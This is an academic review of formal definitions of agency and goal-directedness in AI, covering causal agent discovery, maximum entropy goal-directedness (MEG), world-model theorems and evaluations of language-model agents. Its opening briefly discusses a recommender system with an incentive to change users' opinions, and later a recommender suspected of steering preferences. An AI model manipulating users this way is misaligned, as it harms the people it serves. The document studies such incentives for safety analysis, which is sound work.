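*Agent Incentives* had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the proposal's diagram does not show where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, it reflects how people react to recommended posts. If people had reacted differently, the model would have predicted different clicks and the recommender would have learned a different policy. In that case, the recommender is adapting to its effect on people's opinions, although no path in the diagram shows this.

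They conclude that an analyst can trust incentives read off a diagram only when every mechanism that depends on another belongs to a decision. The same caution applies to results that rule out an intention because a path is missing.

Another case involved *actor-critic* training, in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, follows the estimates. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had objected in 2019 that one could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. The diagram would then show no incentive for the system to influence its surroundings, which is plainly wrong. The discovery algorithm identifies both components as agents, because the critic adapts to changes in the effects of actions and the actor adapts to changes in the critic. Drawing the pair as one agent is also accurate, though less detailed, and shows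 the incentive.

A third diagram showed an agent whose actions a human could override, with an arrow from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could think the agent saw whether it would be overridden before it acted. Drawing the mechanisms separately makes it clear that the agent sees only the state of the world and that its policy depends on the rule for overriding.

These are real improvements, but Kenton and colleagues reached them by working out on paper how each system would adapt. The improvements come almost entirely from the arrows between mechanisms. An analyst could draw the same arrows, and find the same hidden dependence in the recommender, without calling anything an agent.

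### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives an earlier formal definition that needs no interventions. It starts from Dennett's distinction between the physical and intentional stances. The paper calls a system a *device* if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if the best description is a goal that it pursues. A falling stone is a device, since a wish to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" describes it in a few words, while its description as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

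To turn this into a number, let G be the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the system's observed behaviour, and D the average that the device descriptions give. If both kinds of system were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. Described as a device, it responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

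Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps to the right across empty squares, straight towards the red balloon. All ten steps occur in the same situation, and a device could make any of four moves in it. By their formula for devices, which assumes no prior expectation about the move, ten identical moves have a probability of 1/286. The probability that an agent is after the red balloon is 1/4, and the probability that an agent with an unknown error rate makes ten correct moves in a row is 1/11, so together they give 1/44. The other balloons can only add to this. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least

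(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

A puck sliding across ice towards the balloon would get the same score. An observer who expected devices to keep moving in straight lines would give it a lower score. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's expectations and call the probability subjective. They also consider letting the devices include every possible computer program. A program can then contain a description of an agent and an interpreter that works out its actions, which limits how far any behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis. Another choice penalises slow programs. Everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on agents to compensate. This brings the formula closer to intuition, but the adjustment is made to get the expected answer.

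Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. When a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to compress. A method that considers only actual behaviour may also mistake an accidental fit, such as the rock in the pipe, for pursuit of a goal. The mouse on ice supports both objections, because a mouse that goes right from habit behaves the same as one that goes right to get the cheese until somebody moves the cheese.

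On the other hand, an observer can apply the 2018 definition to a recording of a system that nobody can alter. That definition also agrees better with how people talk about AlphaGo, whose fixed network Kenton and colleagues would not count as an agent apart from its training. The two definitions disagree about a system that many people would call a clear example of an artificial agent, so they don't support each other the way the equivalent definitions of computability did.

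### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition could avoid this kind of relativity. They begin with an account from philosophy and biology on which a system with agency has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to reach that goal. Each condition, they say, requires the observer to make a choice:

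- The boundary around a person using a stick might include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, unless the observer has a principle for excluding trivial goals.
- A trained policy adapts, in that it responds differently to different inputs, but it is also a fixed rule that never changes.

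They call the set of choices a *reference frame* and describe the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that the algorithm's labels depend on which variables are recorded. If an experimenter studying the mouse on ice records where the mouse ends up but not whether it gets the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the utility, as though the mouse wanted to be on the right for its own sake. If the experimenter leaves out the direction the mouse tries to go, the algorithm will label its position as the decision.

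The definition is still exact even though it is relative to a choice of variables. Speed is relative too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground, and speed is still exact because there is an exact rule for converting one figure into the other. Carnap asked for exact rules of use, and "agent relative to these variables" has them. A complete statement about agency has to mention the frame, just as one about intention has to mention the reference set.

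Two passengers who get different figures for a speed can convert between their frames to find out whether they disagree. For agency, Kenton and colleagues provide the beginning of a conversion rule: when a utility is left out, its direct causes are labelled as utilities instead, and when a decision is left out, its direct effects are labelled as decisions. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for boundaries, goals or adaptation, though they suggest choosing whichever frame best predicts or explains the system. Until such rules exist, frame-dependence mainly threatens exactness of application. Researchers who choose their variables separately may reach different verdicts on the same chatbot, with no way to tell whether they disagree about the chatbot or have merely described it in different detail.

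### What a system must learn in order to adapt

The results closest to Carnap's idea of fruitfulness concern what a system must have learned if it adapts well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether a system could cope with many changes to its environment without learning what causes what. They measured how well a system copes by its *regret*, which is the best achievable expected utility minus the expected utility it gets.

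A simulated weather forecaster illustrates the proof. The forecaster says "rain" or "dry" and scores 1 for being right. An experimenter, who can control the weather but cannot observe it, wants to know the probability of rain when air pressure is low. Suppose it is 0.8.

The experimenter sets the pressure low, and the forecaster says "rain". The experimenter then announces that, with probability *q*, they will set the pressure low and leave the weather alone, and otherwise they will make the day dry. The chance of rain is now 0.8*q*, so a forecaster with no regret switches to "dry" once *q* falls below 0.625. The experimenter can calculate from the switching point alone that the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the same procedure gives a different figure for high pressure, pressure affects rain.

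By repeating this for every variable that affects the utility, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole causal model from the forecaster's answers. The information must therefore have been in the forecaster's policy already. Richens and Everitt prove this for almost all decision problems that satisfy three conditions:

- The system's action does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility.
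- The best policy depends on what the environment is like.
- The system stays optimal after every mixture of a broad class of changes to individual variables, provided that someone tells it what has changed.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the system has some regret, the reconstructed model is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also ran the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one decision and two hidden variables, and recovered causal models from the policies. The mouse on ice does not meet the first condition, because its move affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to such cases.

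This result counts as a discovery by the earlier test. If the proof had failed, Richens and Everitt would have had no reason to redefine regret. They would have learned that systems can adapt without a causal model, as many successful systems seemed to do. The theorem also lets us apply results from one field to another. Statisticians know that some kinds of data cannot show which of two variables causes the other. The theorem therefore implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes from such data alone.

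### General agents and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction on actions and varied the system's goals while keeping the environment the same. They define a goal as a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A system has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in a sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A *world model* is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

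The proof works by offering the system a series of bets. Suppose the mouse on ice returns to the middle after each attempt, and someone gives it the following goal: in 100 attempts to go right, either reach the right-hand square at most *k* times or reach it more than *k* times. Its first action signals which option it is pursuing. A perfect mouse chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 74 and "at most *k*" from 75 onwards, because 75 is the median number of successes. Anyone watching can infer that it keeps its footing about three quarters of the time. A less competent mouse switches less reliably, so the estimate is rougher. In general the error is at most

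√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.75 and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound is about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. A system that succeeds at longer goals must have a more accurate model, though it can still be badly wrong about the relative frequency of rare events.

Systems that pursue only immediate results are an exception. If the mouse wants only to be on the right a moment from now, it needs to know only that trying to go right is at least as likely to get it there as trying to go left. Either probability alone could still have any value. Richens and colleagues prove that in general nobody can recover a world model from such a system.

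They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every system they trained failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the bound.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that every state is reachable from every other, that the system sees the whole state, and that it never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For systems that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because a mouse that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the system needs to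 be competent at far fewer goals.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", proves less than its title suggests. As Richens and colleagues explain, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic policy, which might mean doing the same thing in every state. Calling such a policy a model just restates an intuition. The newer theorems specify which probabilities the policy contains and how accurate they are but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, don't show that the system uses this information to plan.

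### Whether the theorems need a definition of agency

The proofs of both theorems would still work if "agent" were replaced with "policy with bounded regret" or "policy with a bounded failure rate". Richens and colleagues stress that they assume only competence, which is measurable, and not rationality. They also cover a different class of systems from the one Kenton and colleagues define. A fixed policy that handles many long goals meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent when considered apart from its training. A person who adapts clumsily to changed consequences is an agent under that definition but may not satisfy any useful bound.

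Explicit definitions are always eliminable, so it would be unfair to deny the adaptation definition credit for that alone. It may have helped people find the first theorem. Richens and Everitt, who both co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, cite it when they explain why changes to the environment are a natural test of an agent. The link to the 2025 theorem is weaker because that theorem is about new goals, not changed consequences. Most of the credit for both theorems belongs to regret, a concept reinforcement learning researchers already used.

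Researchers have begun to cite the 2025 theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need such models, but does not test the theorem. The term "world model" is also being used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. If every policy contained a world model in that sense, the theorem would be trivial. Richens and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model's probabilities to be accurate.

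Experimenters could test how far the result applies to language models. They could give an AI agent a series of either-or goals in a simulated environment whose probabilities they know, reconstruct its world model from its choices, and see whether the errors in the reconstruction shrink as the agent masters longer goals. They could then use the reconstructed model to predict how the agent will pursue a goal they have not yet given it.

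## Goal-directedness defined as predictability from a utility function

Kenton and colleagues' test for agency gives only a yes or no answer and requires changing the system's surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a number that describes how a system behaves in its usual surroundings. They started from Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, most people cannot predict a chess program's next move from its code, but they can often predict it by supposing that the program is trying to win.

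*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much more accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a particular utility function than by supposing that it acts at random.

### How to calculate MEG

To predict a system's behaviour from a utility function, we also have to specify how well the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility the system could reach. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it but is otherwise as random as possible. This is called the maximum entropy policy, because entropy is a measure of randomness. Using it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

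For a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β represents competence. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. At high values the policy nearly always picks the best action, and at negative values it favours the worst.

A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system chose, averaged over the system's behaviour. A perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. MEG is the score for the best value of β minus the score for random guessing.

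Take the mouse again, with the cheese equally likely to be on its left or right, and suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also sends the mouse to the cheese 80% of the time, and scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half and scores log ½ = −0.69. MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

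MacDermott and colleagues adapted this method from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a goal from behaviour. If they had fixed β at 1, the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese would have been 88%. Doubling all the utilities would have raised it to 98%, making the mouse seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour had not changed. Choosing the best β each time removes this problem.

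### What MEG adds to a success rate

If the mouse gets the cheese with probability *p*, then

MEG = log 2 + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

| Success rate | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The formula uses only the mouse's success rate, so here MEG is just that rate on another scale. It also loses some information, because a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores the same as one that finds it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they note that one could give failures a minus sign.

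In a given environment, two systems that do equally well at a known goal get the same MEG, however differently they go about it, even when the task has many steps. This follows from a formula in the paper, which shows that as β rises from zero, the advantage over random guessing changes at a rate equal to the system's expected utility minus the expected utility of the predicting policy. The system's behaviour enters the calculation only through its expected utility.

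MEG does add a way to compare tasks. Suppose the mouse has to pass ten forks, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to the cheese. A mouse that always succeeds scores log 1,024, or about 6.9. If half the routes lead to the cheese, a mouse that always succeeds scores only 0.69. The success rate is 100% in both cases, but it is much better evidence of a goal in the first maze.

MEG can also help when the goal is unknown. MacDermott and colleagues' second version considers a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen variables, and keeps the one that predicts best. They give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. We can't calculate a success rate here because nobody has defined success.

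### Desiderata and a theorem about nearer goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties, which they present as desiderata. Rescaling the utilities does not change it. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when the system follows a uniquely best policy. It is also zero for any utility the system cannot affect.

Their theorem on *pseudo-terminal goals* implies that if the mouse's movements affect how hungry it is tonight only through whether it gets the cheese now, its MEG for the cheese is at least as high as its MEG for tonight's hunger. To prove this, one gives each outcome, getting the cheese or not getting it, the average utility of the hunger that follows. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so anything one can predict from a utility function over hunger, one can also predict from a utility function over the cheese.

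An observer therefore does not always have to look far ahead. If a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, and its behaviour shows no sign of a goal for tomorrow, the observer can rule out a goal for next week. This result counts as a discovery because MEG would have been acceptable without it.

The theorem has limited practical value so far. "The state of the world tomorrow" can take an enormous number of values, so a utility function defined over it can fit many kinds of behaviour. The theorem also cannot show whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal arrows can, but it requires an intervention.

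### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried their programs in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal square is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind blows the agent an extra square up. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

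In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made some of its moves at random.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more erratic. The score for the real reward had to fall, because MEG depends only on expected utility and random moves near a cliff greatly reduce it. More surprisingly, when 10% of the moves were random, the fitted utility scored about eleven times as high as the real reward, even though the agent was nearly optimal for the real reward. This is probably because a few falls lose so many points that the agent looks careless everywhere when judged by the real reward.

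In the other experiment, the agent always followed a best policy, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The scores for the real reward mostly fall as the goal grows, with a small rise at the end. The scores for the fitted utility stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than one that rewards any of the four. With one goal square, the fitted utility scored below the real reward. The network could have represented the real reward, so a perfect search would have scored at least as high. MacDermott and colleagues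 warn that their program may not find the best answer.

### Fitting behaviour and predicting it

Dennett ascribed goals because they help us predict behaviour. But MEG measures how well a utility function predicts the same behaviour used to choose β and, if the goal is unknown, the utility function too. A high score shows a good fit to that behaviour, which may not carry over to new circumstances.

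Recall the mouse that always goes left when the cheese is there nine times out of ten, and compare it with one that goes to the cheese 90% of the time, whichever side it is on. Both have a MEG of 0.37 for the cheese, and the best prediction is the same for both: the mouse will go to the cheese nine times out of ten. If an experimenter reverses the odds, this prediction remains right for the mouse that responds to the cheese, but not for the one that always goes left. (Its MEG is still 0.37, because MEG ignores the difference between seeking and avoiding.)

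MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can change when circumstances do. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. They suggest calculating MEG under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work. This is a serious gap in a definition based on prediction, because people who worry about an AI system's goals mainly want to know what it will do in untested situations.

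Closer observation does not always reveal a system's reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that several reward functions may lead to the same best policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves exact conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one of the choices a system might make after a given change in its circumstances.

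The obvious test of this definition is to fit a utility function to some of a system's choices and use it to predict others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 agents, each trained in simulated mazes to find one coloured shape, or one and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two coloured shapes, often a pair it had never had to choose between, and recorded which it reached first. The 24 coloured shapes made 276 pairs.

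They gave each object a score and used the same kind of formula as MEG to turn differences in score into probabilities. If an agent's score for a ring is one point above its score for a cross, and the cross is one point above a diamond, the formula predicts that it will choose the ring over the cross 73% of the time, the cross over the diamond 73%, and the ring over the diamond 88%. No scores would fit an agent that preferred the ring to the cross, the cross to the diamond, and the diamond to the ring. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The training did not require the agents' preferences to be this consistent.

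This is good evidence for the idea behind MEG, though not for MEG itself, which Brown and Young did not use. The agents operated in small mazes, and each object in a held-out pair could also appear in the pairs used for fitting. But the researchers also found from the scores that agents often kept valuing features of the first object after training had moved on to the second. An engineer who looked only at the last stage of training would have missed this.

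Results for language models are weaker. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's internal activity as input. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They fitted a utility function to the model's activity and choices, then predicted its moves from positions not used in the fitting. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned and 45.2% using activity from afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

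While the model was still reasoning, the move it favoured at each check was among the best available 76.7% of the time. So the cruder assumption that it was taking the shortest route would probably have predicted more of its moves than the fitted utility did, although some positions have more than one shortest route.

### The choice of variables

MEG also depends on which variables the researcher scores. A researcher who scores only the cheese can't tell the two mice apart by MEG, because both score 0.37. But their scores for being on the left differ, with 0.69 for the mouse that always goes left and 0.22 for the mouse that follows the cheese, which goes left 82% of the time.

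This remedy is limited because any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for a utility function defined over its own actions, since we can always say that it wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model by the text it produces. A system may also pursue something that nobody thought to include among the variables, which makes its score misleadingly low. Dividing a variable into finer values can change the score too. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and that a low score does not show that the system has none. Although MEG's formal definition is exact, its application therefore is not.

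### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their cases are variations on the mouse example.

In one example, there is no cheese. Every policy, including wandering at random, is then equally good at getting cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. MEG actually gives every such system a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case. That is true, but a score of zero means that the goal does not help to predict the behaviour at all, which is the right result for a mouse that wanders. The same is true of their stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and their mouse that ends up in a black hole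 whichever way it goes.

The example shows that MEG departs from ordinary usage. People would say that someone who digs for treasure on an island where none is buried wants treasure, but MEG gives the digger a score of zero for obtaining it, because the calculation uses the world as it is, not as the digger believes it to be. A researcher could score another variable, such as how much of the island the digger has searched, but would first have to guess the digger's goal.

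Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest point is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. MEG can sometimes distinguish such descriptions, because they predict different behaviour once an experimenter puts cheddar on one side and cream cheese on the other. Where they predict the same behaviour, MEG gives them the same score, and that behaviour provides no evidence for one over another.

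Another difficulty is that MEG tends to favour the narrowest goal that fits the agent's behaviour. In CliffWorld, when the agent's policy was optimal for a goal of four squares, a utility function that favoured the nearest squares scored 35.4, while the real reward scored only 18.9. Similarly, a tennis player who usually wins easily would seem to be aiming for easy wins, even if they cared only about winning.

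In the last variation, two mice smell the same cheese and choose at the same moment, each observing the other's choice. Rajcic and Søgaard's diagram of this contains a loop, which causal models do not allow. But neither mouse can observe a choice the other has not yet made. If each observes the other's previous move, the arrows run forward in time and the loop disappears. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations for such games grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Those calculations are for finding an equilibrium, which a researcher does not need to score what one mouse did. The researcher can treat the other mouse's policy as part of the environment. The score then applies only to that pairing, and may change if the other mouse's policy changes.

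Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, since on Dennett's view, whether a system has goals already depends on whether attributing them helps an observer predict its behaviour. A measure can be exact and useful even if it depends on a choice of description, just as speed depends on a choice of reference frame. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be practical tools, but recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations instead.

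### Looking for goals inside a network

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two ways of generating it. The first is to choose a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. The second is to choose a policy completely at random. Goal-directedness is the probability of getting the policy by the first method divided by the probability of getting it by the second. A classifier can estimate this ratio from a collection of policies in which half come from each method. If it assigns an 80% probability to a policy having come from the first method, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

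In a stricter version, the reward functions are *sparse*: they reward only a few situations, so a good policy must look further ahead. Xu and Rivera looked for something similar in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every word fragment in solutions to math problems, and others to predict only one random fragment per solution. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and correctly placed copies trained to predict ten fragments between the other two kinds.

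That prediction succeeds on new cases, but it is about how somebody trained the model. Xu and Rivera treat training on one random fragment as the counterpart of a sparse reward. They did not show that the resulting copies plan further ahead or pursue anything more persistently.

To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because the same goal can take too many forms inside them.

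The experiment has little bearing on Xu and Rivera's method, which uses the activity of copies of a single model and distinguishes two styles of training rather than two goals. It is also weak evidence for the broader conclusion, because the classifier failed to extract information that the weights contained. A network's weights determine everything it does, so running it on examples of both tasks would show which one it had learned. Also, a network that sorts points into two groups does not pursue a goal in MacDermott and colleagues' sense, since nothing it does affects its surroundings.

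Later evidence suggests that some goals do have a recognisable internal form. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of small programming tasks to carry out in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information forward from earlier text) whose output indicated the next task before the model began to write it. More than 90% of the descriptions they decoded from these heads at the indentation of a new line matched what the model did next. When they copied the heads' output at that position into a half-written program in another language, C++, the model carried out the same task in different code 96% of the time.

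The prompt had spelled out these sub-goals, and the judge, another language model, also accepted partial matches. The results support Rajcic and Søgaard in one respect, their argument that goals lie partly outside the system. Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs that the model does not carry its sub-goal along as it writes. It seems to keep rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far.

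### Performance relative to ability

A keen but clumsy mouse has a low MEG for the cheese, and so does a skilful mouse that can't be bothered. Since MEG for a known goal depends only on expected utility, it can't distinguish them. Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the MEG paper, later proposed a definition that can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

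(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the system does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 that it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two random blocks reach 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities should get it to 17, and its towers average 16. It scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or one half. (The formula cannot score the stone that craves cheese, as it would have to divide zero by zero.)

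Everitt and colleagues assessed a model's capabilities by testing it on parts of each task separately. In the tower task, the model has to measure the blocks with an instrument that makes random errors, and it can measure each block any number of times. They first asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks they estimated to be tallest.

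Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. A third task was to build those towers while a fifth of the actions went wrong and random passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. The last task combined all of this with blocks of unknown height. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all available in spring 2025, attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

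Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model measured blocks significantly less often when this was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. Longer conversations did not fully explain the problem, since Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

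The score also separated ability from effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on that task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in the same task but scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the main evidence that the definition based on ability captures something stable. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower and recorded how persistently each model rebuilt it. Nobody has yet shown that MEG predicts across tasks in this way, so on present evidence the definition based on ability predicts better.

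The advantage is modest. Some of the tasks share parts, such as measuring blocks or comparing arrangements, so some of the agreement was to be expected. A simpler measure, the number of times a model measured a block when that was its only task, did almost as well. It put the models in nearly the same order, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the exception. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing predictive power would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of fields. Their definition also covers only goals given in the prompt. A model that developers have trained to be brief may measure too little because it is pursuing brevity.

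A system can also fall short because it is mistaken about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids and used its internal activity to reconstruct the map it seemed to be following. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on that map. The figure ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls, where two of the four directions are often equally good, to 37.4% in mazes, where usually only one is. These percentages would be more informative alongside a baseline that used maps from other grids, because a random move is often right on a random map.

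Arghal and colleagues also placed a key on grids that had no door. The model reached its goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A tester who scored the model only on the goal in its prompt would have seen occasional mistakes. Scoring it on the key as well might have revealed its tendency to move towards the key. MEG for unknown goals should be suitable for this, but Arghal and colleagues did not calculate it.
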